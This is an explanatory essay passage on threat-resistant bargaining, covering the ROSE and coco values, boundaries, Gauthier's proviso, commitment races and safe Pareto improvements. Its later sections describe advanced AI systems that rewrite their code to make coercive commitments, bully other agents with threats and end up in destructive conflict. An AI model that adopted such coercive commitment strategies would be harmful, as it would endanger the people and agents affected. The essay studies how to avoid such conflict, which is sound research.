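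Diffractor proves that extra powers of destruction never change the ROSE value. Suppose that, in addition to any other action, each player can destroy some of either player's payoff with no other effect. When Ann moves first, destroying 100 of Bo's payoff lowers both the largest total and the most he can get for himself by 100, so the difference between them, which is what she can extract, stays the same. Destroying her own payoff would only lower the total. When Bo moves first, Ann's new powers do not improve the best payoff she can get by herself, so they do not affect what he can extract. The coco value, by contrast, would give Ann 50 more for having the power to destroy 100 of Bo's payoff.

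The ROSE value also has no sudden jump. If harming Bo earned Ann 0.5, she could get 2.5 by refusing his contract and harming him, so he could extract only 7.5. Ann would then get 5.25 and Bo 4.75. Bo gives her a little extra for giving up something she slightly enjoys, and the amount doesn't depend on how much it would have hurt him.

Diffractor also relates the rule to randomised acceptance. Each side treats as fair the outcome in which it moves first, and prevents the other from getting more than it would in that outcome. For the neighbours, this gives a disagreement point of (2, 2), and they split the gains from there.

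#### A case where no other rule works

The argument for ROSE is strongest where only Bo can act and Ann can do nothing but pay him. Let m be the most Bo can get without payment. The ROSE value gives him m and gives Ann s − m. Diffractor proves that no other rule is unaffected by added powers of destruction and also has four further properties. The players reach the largest total, each gets at least what they can guarantee, duplicate actions make no difference, and removing one of Bo's actions never raises his value. The proof has four steps:

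1. Give Bo a button that pays him m and Ann s − m, and remove every other action that would leave Ann with less than s − m. Bo can now guarantee himself m and Ann can guarantee herself s − m. Together these use up the whole total, so this must be the solution.
2. Let Bo also destroy as much of either player's payoff as he likes. By assumption, the solution stays the same.
3. Restore the actions removed in the first step. None of them gives Bo more than m or Ann more than s − m, so he could get the same results by pressing the button and destroying something. They are duplicates, and the solution again stays the same.
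4. Take away the button and the powers of destruction. Bo has lost actions, so he can't get more than m, but he can still guarantee himself m. He therefore gets exactly m, and Ann gets the rest.

When both players can act, Diffractor has a similar proof but does not find its axioms entirely convincing.

#### More players, and no money

With three or more players, Diffractor first tried treating each group as a single player facing everyone else. This can leave someone worse off than they would be alone. Suppose one member of a shared house gets 0 by wrecking it and −1 by holding back, while the others value the house highly. Any group this member joins takes on the loss of 1 from holding back, so almost every group is worse off with them in it. The rule therefore gives them just above −1, when they could get 0 by wrecking the house. The final version puts all the players in a random order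 and lets each extract what they can from those who come later. Everyone then gets at least what they can guarantee alone.

If the players cannot pay each other, there may be several ROSE solutions. With two players, every ROSE solution is at least as good for both as tossing a coin and giving the winner their favourite outcome among those the other would not walk away from. Nash's solution does not always do this well. Diffractor tentatively suggests a further round of bargaining over which ROSE solution to use.

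### Conditional threats and prices

The theorem covers only destruction that happens whatever the other side does. Diffractor concedes that ROSE still rewards conditional threats, which are not carried out if the other side gives in.

Suppose Ann can sign a contract that gives her all 10, and can harm Bo unless he signs it too. He gets 0 by signing and −2 by refusing, so she can extract 10 instead of 8. If Bo can't make the same kind of threat, Ann gets 6 and Bo gets 4. If he can, he can also extract 10, and the split returns to 5 and 5.

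Beyond a certain point, threatening more damage doesn't help Ann. Even if she could do 40 of harm instead of 4, she could not extract more than the 10 that the contract divides, whereas the coco value would give her 24 and leave Bo with −14. Diffractor therefore thinks that conditional threats gain much less under ROSE. But this limit holds only if the contract can't make Bo pay out of his own pocket. If it can, Ann can extract 12 by threatening 4 of harm, while Bo can still extract only 10, because Ann can get 0 by refusing. The split is then 6 and 4, the same as in Nash's threat game, and threatening more harm would give Ann a larger share.

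ROSE then does worse than the coco value in one respect. If Ann would lose 3 by harming Bo, the coco value would change to 5 each, but ROSE would still give Ann 6 and Bo 4, because the amount she can extract depends only on how badly Bo would do by refusing.

A second objection is that ROSE can give too little to someone who has done useful work. One reader imagined a baker who has already baked a loaf and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. The baker has no use for the loaf, so he would hand it over for one cent, and ROSE gives him only that. The reader asked how an honest baker could make a profit.

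The same reader offered a partial answer. If the ingredients cost $1, the baker can phone the customer before baking, and she can commit to paying $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want bread, she can commit to paying $2.02 if she does. The baker then covers his costs, but his average profit is still only one cent.

He does much better if he can name a price and refuse to sell for less. The sale then needs both sides' agreement, and ROSE splits the gain equally. If the loaf is worth $4 to the customer and nothing to him, the price is $2. So the ROSE value depends on which actions the analyst includes in the payoff table. This is also true of the neighbours' split. If the only contract on offer paid the whole 10 to Ann, and any sharing had to come from a later payment, ROSE would give her 8 and Bo 2. The coco value would not change.

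The baker's price has the same form as Ann's threat. He throws the loaf away unless the customer pays, and she harms Bo unless he signs. Another reader noted that conditional threats are hard to distinguish from conditional rewards. A third doubted that a rule should resist all conditional threats, and gave the example of someone who defends their gold against a thief. Defending it makes stealing much less attractive, but the thief has no grounds for complaint.

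We could separate the two cases by asking what each side would have if they had never met. The baker's customer would have no bread, while Bo would be unharmed. But this test requires a fixed starting point, and many games do not have one. Diffractor later reported a different rule that provably avoids the problem with conditional threats, but said it still needed a lot of work.

### What each rule gives up

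The rules respond differently when Ann's options change. The table assumes that contracts divide only the 10 and that nobody can add a conditional threat:

| Ann's and Bo's shares | Original example | Ann can do 8 of harm | Harming Bo earns Ann 0.5 | Ann cannot leave Bo alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coco value | 6, 4 | 8, 2 | 6.75, 3.25 | 6, 4 |
| Equilibrium fallbacks | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 7.25, 2.75 | 6.5, 3.5 |
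| ROSE value | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5.25, 4.75 | 5.5, 4.5 |

The coco value doesn't resist threats, but under it Ann never gains by losing an option, as the last column shows. Under the other two rules she does better if she can't leave Bo alone, so she has a reason to remove that option, much as the people with the shared lawn had a reason to break their sprinklers. Under ROSE, only the player who moves first is guaranteed never to gain by losing an option. The equilibrium rule is also discontinuous, since a tiny change in how much a player loses by doing harm can move Ann's share by 2.

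Groups can threaten to leave as well as to do harm. In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, Vohra and Ray (2025) maximise the product of everyone's gains over their individual disagreement payoffs. What a group could get by leaving serves only as a minimum for its members' combined share. Suppose Ann, Bo and Cleo can share 12 together and get nothing alone, but Ann and Bo could get 6 without Cleo. An equal split gives Ann and Bo 8 between them, which is more than they could get by leaving, so everyone gets 4. The Shapley value, which averages what each person adds to every possible group, would give Ann and Bo 5 each and Cleo 2. If Ann and Bo could get 9 without Cleo, Vohra and Ray's solution would give them 4.5 each and Cleo 3.

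None of these rules protects Bo unless Ann accepts it too. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) points out that such solutions require the agents to agree on what is fair, which even advanced AIs might fail to do. If neither neighbour buys the equipment for doing more harm, Ann gets 6 under the coco value and 5 under either of the other rules, so she would lose 1 by switching. If both expect to buy it, the coco value leaves her with 5 after she has paid for it, and Bo with 3. Under either alternative, neither would buy it and both would get 5, so Ann would lose nothing by switching. If they could then buy a second round of equipment on the same terms, the coco value would leave her with 4, and she would do better under either of the other rules.

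## Agreeing on the fallback before bargaining over the deal

Ann has little reason to give up a division rule that rewards her for being able to do more damage. Bo could instead try to agree with her on what each of them will do if the talks fail, before they bargain over how to divide the 10. If they agreed to leave each other alone, the disagreement point would stay at (2, 2), and the coco value, equilibrium fallbacks and the ROSE value would all give them 5 each.

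### Boundaries that protect the fallback

Critch thinks that boundaries may already protect the fallbacks before anyone starts to negotiate. A boundary, in his sense, is a layer that separates a living system from its surroundings, physically or cognitively. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall and a national border. An agent with a boundary can break off the talks, withdraw behind the boundary and use whatever it has there. For many people that place is their home. Norms such as "mind your own business" simplify bargaining outside the home because they give everyone a known payoff to go back to.

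To find the disagreement point, Critch would first ask whether a physical boundary already separates the agents, and how strong it is. If there is none, he would ask whether a social convention protects them. If there is no convention either, he would ask whether the agents would have decided to respect each other's boundaries behind a veil of ignorance, before the negotiation. If so, he suggests, they may already have agreed acausally on a convention. He presents these as research ideas, without a formal model.

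A physical boundary can keep threats from affecting the deal without blocking all harm, as long as an attacker would lose at least as much as the target. Suppose a fence between the neighbours stops three quarters of any harm. Ann could then do 1 of harm to Bo and Bo could do 0.5 to her, and either would still lose 1 by attacking. In Nash's threat game, neither could get a larger share by threatening the other, so they would split the 10 equally. If the fence stopped only half the harm, Ann would get 5.5.

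A convention can have the same effect by making the attacker lose more. If the rest of the street would make Ann lose another 3 for harming Bo, she would lose 4 in all, as much as he would, so her threat would be worth nothing. For Bo, a penalty of 1 would be enough. Ann's penalty has to be larger because she can do more damage while losing the same amount herself. Somebody also has to impose the penalty, as the police did in Critch's case of the arrested negotiator.

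Jan Kulveit, a reader of Critch's essay, objected that people who study living systems have long understood the importance of boundaries, and mentioned Karl Friston's work. Critch agreed but said that economics and game theory had not adequately addressed the subject. Another reader remarked that boundaries usually need holes to be useful. This is a problem for bargainers because, if the project requires Ann and Bo to enter each other's gardens through a gate, an attacker could use the same gate.

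Boundaries also give less guidance when one side can hurt the other without crossing one. In Sebenius's example, the sole supplier of a vital component can ruin its customer just by stopping deliveries.

### A hierarchy of bargains

In his reply to Critch, Vladimir Nesov suggested that agents who can affect each other's no-deal payoffs might bargain over those payoffs too, possibly acausally. Each bargain has to respect the current boundaries. If it would violate them, the encounter escalates from trade towards conflict, and the agents can try another bargain with tighter, less comfortable boundaries. If that fails too, they escalate again. For example, Ann and Bo might start by treating each other's gardens as off limits. If that bargain fails, they might stop respecting the gardens but still agree to stay out of each other's houses.

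Nesov thought the sequence might continue until the agents can no longer judge how good or bad an outcome is. He did not know what would happen then. One agent might put the world in a state where the other can't function as an agent at all, which he considered a worse violation of that agent's boundaries than destroying it. His comment is an informal sketch and doesn't cover how the agents choose their terms at each level, how often they fail, or why they would stop escalating.

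The calculations that follow are not Nesov's. They apply his idea to the neighbours, using only two levels. Ann and Bo first try to divide the 10 with harm ruled out. If they fail, each can walk away with 2, or either can escalate to a second round in which both threaten harm. If the second round succeeds, they get 6 and 4, as in Nash's threat game. With probability q it breaks down and they harm each other, which leaves them with −1 and −3. Escalation is therefore worth

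Ann: 6 × (1 − q) − 1 × q = 6 − 7q
Bo: 4 × (1 − q) − 3 × q = 4 − 7q

Ann would rather escalate than walk away with 2 if q is below 4/7 (about 57%). In that case, both neighbours know during the first round that failing to agree will lead to the second, so the first-round disagreement point is (6 − 7q, 4 − 7q) instead of (2, 2). The surplus is 14q, their expected joint loss from breakdown, and splitting it equally gives them 6 and 4 again. The harm they could do in the second round therefore still determines the agreement, even though they have ruled out harm in the first.

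If q is above 57%, neither neighbour would escalate unless they had committed to it. The disagreement point is then (2, 2) and they get 5 each. So the outer boundary protects Bo only if the next stage is dangerous enough to deter Ann.

More levels reduce the danger. If the first round also fails with probability q, Ann expects 6 − 7q² and Bo expects 4 − 7q². With q at 10%, a single round of talks under threat loses them a combined 1.4 on average. One earlier round reduces that loss to 0.14, and a second reduces it to 0.014. But Ann still expects 2 more than Bo, however many levels they add.

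### A pact not to threaten

Ann and Bo could also make the earlier bargain openly, by signing a pact that rules out harm. Suppose the pact involves no payment, and that without threats they always agree on 5 each. Bo gains from the pact whatever q is. Ann would get 5 instead of 6 − 7q, so she signs only if q is above 1/7, or about 14%.

The risk of breakdown must be higher for her to sign the pact if Bo can't threaten her in return. She would then expect 6.5 − 5.5q without the pact, and would sign only if q were above 27%. Bo's power to retaliate therefore makes restraint more attractive to her. The risk must also be higher if talks without threats break down as often as talks with them. The pact would then be worth only 5 − 3q to her, and she would sign only if q were above 25%.

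When the risk of breakdown is too low for Ann to sign the pact, Bo can pay her to sign. The pact saves the 14q that breakdowns would have wasted. If they bargain over the pact while both can still threaten harm, each gets half of this saving on top of what they expected without the pact. They give up their threats and split the 10 equally, and Bo pays Ann 1 for signing, so Ann ends up with 6 and Bo with 4.

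The economist James Buchanan considered payments of this kind in his theory of how a state could arise from anarchy. In *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of his book *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he rejects the assumption that everybody starts out equal, because people differ in their preferences, abilities and surroundings. According to Econlib, anarchy in his theory produces a "natural distribution", from which people negotiate a constitution. They begin with a "disarmament contract", in which everyone agrees to give up predatory behaviour.

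*Something Troubling in James Buchanan's Theory* (Lemieux, 2014) quotes a passage in which Buchanan says people may be unable to settle who owns what "until and unless some unilateral transfers are made". Lemieux found the passage intriguing or troubling. In the neighbours' case, Bo's payment of 1 is such a transfer, and he makes it only because Ann could hurt him more than he could hurt her.

A pact also has to cover preparations for harm, and the parties may have no way to enforce that part. Anbarci and colleagues designed their model of guns and land for this situation. They cite the article of the Japanese constitution that renounces war and armed forces as an example of a norm against threats. Japan has had self-defence forces since the 1950s, but Anbarci and colleagues saw continuing resistance within the country to a military in proportion to its economy. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed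 Resource* extends their model to parties who can also trade. If the gains from trade are large, either equal sacrifice or splitting the surplus can support peace with no arming, whereas Nash bargaining always leads to some arming.

#### Choosing behind the veil

Suppose the neighbours choose between threats and restraint before they know who will be Ann and who will be Bo. Each then expects 5 − 7q if they allow threats and 5 if they don't, so they prefer restraint if there is any risk of breakdown. Neither has to compensate the other for agreeing, because neither knows yet who will be stronger.

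The result changes gradually if they know more. Let π be an agent's probability of turning out to be Ann. The agent expects 4 + 2π − 7q with threats, and prefers restraint if

q > (2π − 1) ÷ 7

If an agent is 50% likely to be Ann, any risk is enough. An agent who is 75% likely to be Ann needs a risk above 7%, one who is 90% likely needs a risk above 11%, and one who already knows she is Ann needs a risk of 14%.

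But the real Ann does know. Critch's third question concerns an agreement she would have made in a situation she was never in, and there are many such agreements. For example, she would have promised Bo the whole 10 if somebody had offered her enough money last year. Nobody did, so Bo can't demand the 10. Anyone who thinks the agreement behind the veil binds her has to explain why that imaginary situation counts and the imaginary offer of money doesn't. Carlsmith's doubt about which standpoint an agent should choose its policy from applies here too.

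An earlier bargain can therefore prevent the waste that threats cause. But if the neighbours know their positions and make that bargain under threat, they still get the shares that the threats would have given them. To keep threats from affecting the shares, they would have to measure gains from a baseline that doesn't depend on what either could threaten.

### Telling a threat from an offer

Philosophers have looked for such a baseline to define coercion. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* traces most of the modern discussion to a 1969 article by Robert Nozick. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off than a baseline if they don't comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off than the baseline if they do. Nozick distinguished a statistical baseline, which is what would normally happen, from a moral baseline, which is what ought to happen.

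The normal and moral baselines usually agree, but Nozick described a case where they don't. A slave owner beats a slave every morning, and one day proposes to skip the next day's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick used whichever course of events the recipient prefers as the baseline. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat.

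The choice of baseline also matters for Ann and Bo. If they have always left each other alone, Ann's proposal to harm Bo unless he accepts 3.5 is a threat by either standard. But suppose she has harmed him every year for as long as anyone can remember, and he has never retaliated. By the statistical baseline, she would be offering to stop, not making a threat. The disagreement point would be (1, −2), and she would get 6.5 through ordinary bargaining. Under a purely statistical baseline, she would therefore benefit from starting the habit early.

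It can also classify ordinary bargaining as a threat. The ethics handout *Coercion* (2026) describes Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than before. He is only making a poorer offer. Similarly, if Bo has come to expect 5 from the project every year and Ann now insists on 6 for herself, she offers him less than he is used to. But she isn't threatening him if refusing would still leave him with 2.

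According to Kiener, Joel Feinberg criticised Nozick's account of the two baselines, and David Lyons criticised Nozick's reliance on what the recipient prefers. Other philosophers have tried to define coercion without moral judgements. Serena Olsaretti compares the consequences with an objective list of needs, while Scott Anderson avoids baselines and looks for a large difference in power. Both accounts can count a robber and a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" as coercing someone. Defenders of moral baselines count only illegitimate proposals as coercive, which critics consider circular.

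Circularity is a particular problem for bargainers. Ann and Bo want a baseline to tell them what a fair agreement would be, but if they first have to know what each is entitled to, they must answer much the same question before they can begin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* reports that even Alan Wertheimer, who defended a moral baseline, thought that several baselines were useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue. The notes also discuss an account under which it is coercive for Smith to charge Jones a fee for giving up television, if Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's watching it. Most people would say that Smith may watch what he likes, which is itself a judgement about where Smith's boundary lies.

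### Excluding the gains from predation

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) proposed a baseline specifically for bargaining. He rejected Harsanyi's baseline, which is the threat point, and Buchanan's, which is the outcome when people each do what is best for themselves without cooperating. Gauthier's baseline excludes anything people gain by making others worse off. He took this condition, called the proviso, from Nozick's reading of John Locke, who held that people who acquire goods must leave "enough, and as good" for others.

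In the original example, Buchanan's baseline and Gauthier's give the same result, because neither neighbour gains by doing harm. They differ if harm pays:

| Baseline | Shares in the original example | Shares if harming Bo earns Ann 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat point (Harsanyi) | 6, 4 | 6.75, 3.25 |
| No cooperation (Buchanan) | 5, 5 | 7.25, 2.75 |
| No gains from predation (Gauthier) | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

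In this simple game, Buchanan's baseline is the same as equilibrium fallbacks. Only Gauthier's baseline leaves the split unchanged when Ann finds a way to profit from harming Bo.

#### Better or worse than what?

To tell whether one person has made another worse off, Gauthier compares the result with what would have happened if the first person had been absent, as Hubin and Lambeth (1988) explain in *Providing for Rights*. In his example, a fisherman dumps waste in a river and kills fish downstream. This harms his neighbour there but doesn't take advantage of him, because the fisherman is no better off than he would be if nobody lived downstream. He therefore doesn't violate the proviso.

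Ann's threat is a difficult case for this account. If she carried it out, she would have 1, which is less than the 2 she would have in Bo's absence, so she would have hurt Bo without gaining by it, much like the fisherman. One of Gauthier's statements of the proviso forbids making others worse off unless this is necessary to avoid becoming worse off oneself, which clearly rules out Ann's harm. Another forbids only bettering oneself through interaction that makes someone else worse off, which rules it out less clearly. Gauthier presumably meant to exclude such harm, since he rejected the threat point.

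Hubin and Lambeth think the proviso is too weak in some cases. It lets people do any amount of damage to others to avoid a slight loss of their own, so they would add a proportionality requirement. The proviso also fails if somebody worse would take the offender's place. A cruel slave owner could argue that he has not made his slaves worse off, because without him they would belong to an even crueller owner.

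In other cases they think the proviso is too strong. Someone who punishes an attacker may deter others and so end up better off than if the attacker had never existed, while the attacker ends up worse off. The proviso would then forbid a punishment that most people consider legitimate. The same objection applies if Ann threatens Bo and he harms her so that his other neighbours hear about it. Hubin and Lambeth suggest treating the proviso as a principle for a world in which everyone complies with it. That avoids the problem but gives Bo no guidance once Ann has threatened him.

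They also ask how long an absence we should imagine. If we imagine that the other person never existed, parents could treat their children very badly without making them worse off, since the children would not exist without them. If we imagine only a brief absence, winning an ordinary competition could violate the proviso. Bo gets 2 when Ann leaves him alone, but if she were absent, he might have had a friendlier neighbour with a more profitable project, or an empty house next door.

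#### A baseline that ignores weapons but not strength

Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, examines whether self-interested people would choose Gauthier's baseline. He treats the choice as a coordination problem. In his example, two people can each adopt one of two standards of fairness, and each prefers a different standard. If they adopt the same one, the person it favours gets 3 and the other gets 2. If they adopt different ones, both get nothing.

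One argument for Gauthier's baseline is that it removes the reason to prey on others. In Koons's example, if predation doesn't affect the baseline, nobody gains from it, so both people refrain and get 3 each. If it does affect the baseline, a lone predator gets 4 and the victim gets 1, so both become predators and get 2 each. It seems that rational people would agree to leave predation out of the baseline.

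Koons thinks this argument has a crucial flaw, because people could use a hypothetical baseline instead. They could work out how each would do in a fight with only their natural abilities, ignoring everything they had spent on attack or defence. Nobody would then have a reason to arm, but the strong would still get more. For example, Ann and Bo could agree to count the harm they can do now and ignore any equipment they buy later. Neither would then buy any, and they would still split the 10 into 6 and 4.

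So avoiding waste isn't enough to justify an equal split. But Koons's hypothetical baseline is hard to apply in practice, because the neighbours would have to agree on who would win a fight that never happened, and each would have a reason to exaggerate. They can, however, observe what each has when left alone.

Strength matters less when more people are bargaining. If a strong but unproductive person claims so much that the others would be better off without her, they can join forces and exclude her. Koons concludes that a person can claim only as much as leaves the others at least as well off as they would be on their own. As a society grows, each person's share approaches what they add to it, and the choice of baseline matters less.

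But some bargainers can also get more for themselves by forming a bloc. In one of Koons's examples, three people who bargain separately get 2 each. If two of them commit to each other beforehand and bargain as a bloc, the same rule gives those two 3 each and the third person 1.5.

### Norms that cover many bargains

Critch's suggestion that agents may already have agreed to respect boundaries applies beyond any particular pair of neighbours, and he later developed it into an idea he calls acausal normalcy. He argues that agents who can never meet don't have to simulate each other or trade one to one. Each can ask which norms would be broadly acceptable to all the agents asking the same question. He thinks moral philosophers have been doing roughly this for a long time.

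His main candidates are norms about boundaries, because boundaries are basic to the existence of anything that could follow a norm. One example is that alien civilisations should get our consent in some fashion before they visit Earth. People often break such norms, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey them.

The reasoning seems circular, since each agent supports a norm because the others would support it for the same reason. Critch answers with a short result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement "both neighbours respect the boundary". Suppose each neighbour follows the rule "respect the boundary if it is provable that a proof of x would make x true". The argument then goes as follows:

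1. If x is true, then "if x is provable, x is true" holds as well, because its conclusion holds.
2. This is a matter of logic, so whenever x is provable, "if x is provable, x is true" is provable too.
3. By the neighbours' rule, x is then true. Steps 2 and 3 together therefore prove "if x is provable, x is true".
4. Since that statement now has a proof, the neighbours' rule applies, and both respect the boundary.

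The argument reaches the same kind of conclusion as the one for two FairBots, but without Löb's theorem. The same four steps work for any joint action, including signing a contract that gives Ann 9 and Bo 1, so the argument doesn't show which norm the agents will adopt.

#### The same norm in strong and weak positions

A participant in the online discussion of threat-resistant bargaining suggested that theorists have been wrong to focus on individual bargains. The same norms and ideas influence people's behaviour in many separate bargains. On this view, most of the bargaining takes place between those episodes, as the norms adjust to all of them.

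This suggestion gives Ann a reason for restraint even if she knows who she is. Suppose she will bargain with many neighbours and be in the stronger position in a fraction π of those cases. If one norm covers all of them, her average payoffs are the same as those calculated for the veil. If she is stronger half the time, she prefers a norm of restraint whatever the risk of breakdown, but if she is always stronger, she prefers it only when that risk is above 14%. Very powerful agents may therefore have little interest in such a norm, unless they think they might meet somebody stronger.

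The calculation also assumes that the other side follows the same norm. If it might not, restraint is risky. Suppose each agent is equally likely to be in Ann's position or Bo's, and any negotiation that involves a threat breaks down 10% of the time. An agent's average payoffs are then:

| | Other agent shows restraint | Other agent threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Agent shows restraint | 5 | 3.5 |
| Agent threatens | 5.5 | 4.3 |

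This is another prisoner's dilemma. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the other's should show restraint only if the two choices match with probability above 74%. So the preference for restraint behind the veil depends on choosing one rule for everybody. An agent that chooses only for itself also needs to be fairly sure the others will choose the same way.

People who meet can make restraint conditional, and threaten only those who threaten them. Koons describes how such a norm might wear away. People who deal with anyone, including those who demand unfair terms, benefit from the deterrence that stricter people provide without losing any deals, so the strict have a reason to relax. His remedy is for strict people to refuse to deal with tolerant people too, and with anyone who fails to do the same. But he thinks this would stabilise any standard of fairness that everyone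 adopted. Agents who never meet have no dealings to refuse, so they would have to predict each other well enough to make their restraint conditional.

Distant agents seem unlikely to arrive at the same norm independently. Koons thinks people usually settle on the standard that stands out, often because their society already uses it. He borrows David Hume's example of rowers who keep to the rhythm they have found by trial and error. Distant agents have no such shared history, so they would have to rely on whatever is simple and general enough to occur to all of them. DiGiovanni's doubts about whether agents will settle on the same bargaining policy apply to norms as well. Critch himself expects civilisations to disagree internally about what the norms are, though he thinks the norms would probably allow them time to work it out.

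"Respect boundaries" is a good candidate because it is simple, but agents also have to agree on where the boundaries are. Suppose Ann and Bo each harm anyone who crosses their boundaries and no one else. If each believes they own the strip of land between their houses, Ann will see Bo's new flower bed there as an intrusion, and Bo will see her digging it up as an attack. They end up at (−1, −3) even though both follow the same norm.

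## Limiting the loss when commitments conflict

Ann and Bo can end up harming each other even if they agree about where every boundary lies. Suppose Ann commits to accepting no less than 6, Bo commits to accepting no less than 5, and both commit to doing harm if the talks fail. No division of the 10 satisfies both, so Ann gets −1 and Bo gets −3. Their demands exceed the total by only 1, but together they end up with 14 less than if they had agreed on a division.

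Both commitments may have looked reasonable, because each neighbour was following a different idea of fairness. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a similar case with two advanced AI systems. Each changes itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They meet many years later and fight an all-out war.

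### The race to commit

Kokotajlo's agents choose actions entirely for their expected consequences, even if somebody created those consequences to pressure them. He calls them bullies because they make threats when they expect the other side to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation. When two such agents meet, the one who commits first can get much more.

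For example, suppose Ann and Bo can each commit today to demanding a share of 7 and harming the other if they refuse. Whoever waits and then finds that the other has committed accepts 3. If both wait, they settle on 5 each.

| | Bo commits to 7 | Bo waits |
|---|---|---|
| Ann commits to 7 | −1, −3 | 7, 3 |
| Ann waits | 3, 7 | 5, 5 |

Ann assigns probability c to Bo also committing today. Her expected payoff is 7 − 8c if she commits and 5 − 2c if she waits, so she commits if c is below one third. Bo would lose more from mutual harm, so he commits only if he thinks the chance that Ann is committing is below one quarter. If both underestimate this risk, they both commit and harm each other.

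Kokotajlo argues that the advantage of being early pushes even intelligent agents to commit before they have thought enough to foresee this problem and find a better commitment. They would all gain by first learning more about the world and each other, but each gains individually by committing sooner. He expects the problem to be worse for advanced AI than for people, because an AI could make a devastating commitment just by altering its code, and could more easily convince others that it had done so. He isn't certain that it is a big problem, but thinks the stakes justify much more work on it.

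#### What it means to be first

Kokotajlo points out that "first" does not refer to clock time. Suppose Bo works out in March that Ann will commit to 7 in July, so he settles for 3. In July, Ann commits without having thought about Bo. She wins the race, although he decided four months earlier, because he based his decision on his prediction of hers.

An agent can therefore gain an advantage by not thinking about the other side, but then it can't notice that the two sides' commitments conflict. In acausal bargaining, many other agents may be observing an agent's reasoning and basing their decisions on it. Kokotajlo thinks this makes bluffing impossible and puts the agent under constant pressure to commit before thinking further.

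#### Whether updateless agents escape

An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from its starting beliefs, even if it later learns something that would make another action better. Bo can't push an updateless Ann into accepting 3 just by committing before she does. But she still has to choose her policy, and her starting beliefs may be wrong.

Suppose Ann believes that 20% of the people she will meet demand 7 whatever her policy is, and that the rest demand it only from people who give in. She always gets 3 if she gives in, but expects 7 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.2 = 5.4 if she insists on 7 herself, so she insists. If the true figure is 80%, insisting brings her only 0.6 on average. An ordinary agent would start giving in once it discovered this, but Ann keeps insisting unless her policy allowed for the mistake.

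Becoming updateless is also a way to compete in the commitment race. Kokotajlo compares it to making many commitments at once, and says that agents have strong incentives to do it as soon as possible. Before doing so, they still have to decide how long to think about game theory and other agents' programs. He once resolved to be updateless, and is now glad that he couldn't commit to anything.

### When each side learns what the other has done

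Kokotajlo describes the race informally. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) sets out the order of events in more detail for two AI agents that can make credible commitments. As in a program game, each agent eventually commits to a program that will bargain for it, but the agents can choose their programs at different times and commit in stages.

The model divides time at a point T, the first time at which each agent knows which program the other has committed to. The agents' own choices determine when this happens. Before T, an agent can do three things:

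- It can commit to limits on its program, such as never accepting less than half, or hand its remaining decisions to a successor that follows a particular decision theory.
- It can open or close an information channel through which it would learn of the other's commitments.
- It can prepare, for example by thinking more or by developing better ways to make commitments.

Ann might close her channel if she has a sophisticated program in mind but can't yet commit to it credibly. Bo has a reason to commit to 7 in the meantime only if he expects news of it to influence her, so she removes that reason by visibly closing the channel. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky, because Bo might do the same.

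After T, the programs report their demands and what they will do if bargaining fails, and they can still respond to each other. In DiGiovanni's simplified example, a program demands everything if it can prove that the other would eventually accept. Otherwise, it insists on half and fights if they disagree. Bargaining ends when the programs agree or lock in incompatible demands.

A delay before each side can verify the other's commitment makes conflict more likely. CLR gives the example of two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either sees what the other has done. It seems each could add a clause that drops the demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But if Bo sees that Ann will drop her demand, he has a reason to demand more, so Ann may prefer to leave the clause out.

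DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are credible, that neither agent has private information and that only two agents interact at a time, so reputation plays no part. But he doesn't assume that the agents hold accurate beliefs about each other, follow the same decision theory or reach an equilibrium. The model therefore doesn't predict how Ann and Bo would divide the 10, though it does explain how two careful agents could reach T with demands of 6 and 5.

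### Making a breakdown less costly

If the neighbours can't rule out a clash of commitments, they can try to lose less when one happens. A reader of *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggested commitments that punish the other side only in proportion to the overlap, much like Yudkowsky's plan of accepting outcomes that are worse for both. With a penalty of 0.5 instead of the earlier 0.1, the neighbours would end up with 4 and 3. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* acknowledges the flaw in its original argument but still suggests that its proposal might stop a small overlap from escalating to disaster.

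Such penalties change what each side gets for a given demand. A safe Pareto improvement keeps the demands the same and changes only how the conflict is carried out. CLR defines it as a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

Ann and Bo could agree to bargain as before, but to leave each other alone wherever they would have harmed each other. If their demands are compatible, nothing changes. If they aren't, Ann gets 2 instead of −1 and Bo gets 2 instead of −3. They can make this agreement without agreeing on what is fair or predicting what either will demand.

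Unlike the pact against threats discussed earlier, this arrangement lets Ann keep the benefit of her threat. If the talks break down with probability q and otherwise give the neighbours 6 and 4, the arrangement raises Ann's expected payoff from 6 − 7q to 6 − 4q and Bo's from 4 − 7q to 4 − 2q. Both gain whenever there is any risk of breakdown, though Bo still gets the smaller share.

#### Instructions to a representative

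People may find it hard to bargain as though a breakdown would be terrible when they know it will be mild. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) study players who leave the bargaining to representatives. The players trust their representatives' skill but don't know how the representatives will play. The players can jointly restrict the actions their representatives may consider and tell them to value the outcomes differently.

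Suppose Ann's and Bo's representatives would both threaten harm. The neighbours could forbid harm and instruct the representatives to treat being left alone after a breakdown as if it were worth −1 to Ann and −3 to Bo. To the representatives, the new game has the same structure and payoffs as the old one. If they play identical games in the same way, they will make the same demands and negotiations will break down equally often, but a breakdown will leave Ann and Bo alone instead of harming them. The guarantee depends on the representatives playing identical games in the same way, but not on how likely they are to agree.

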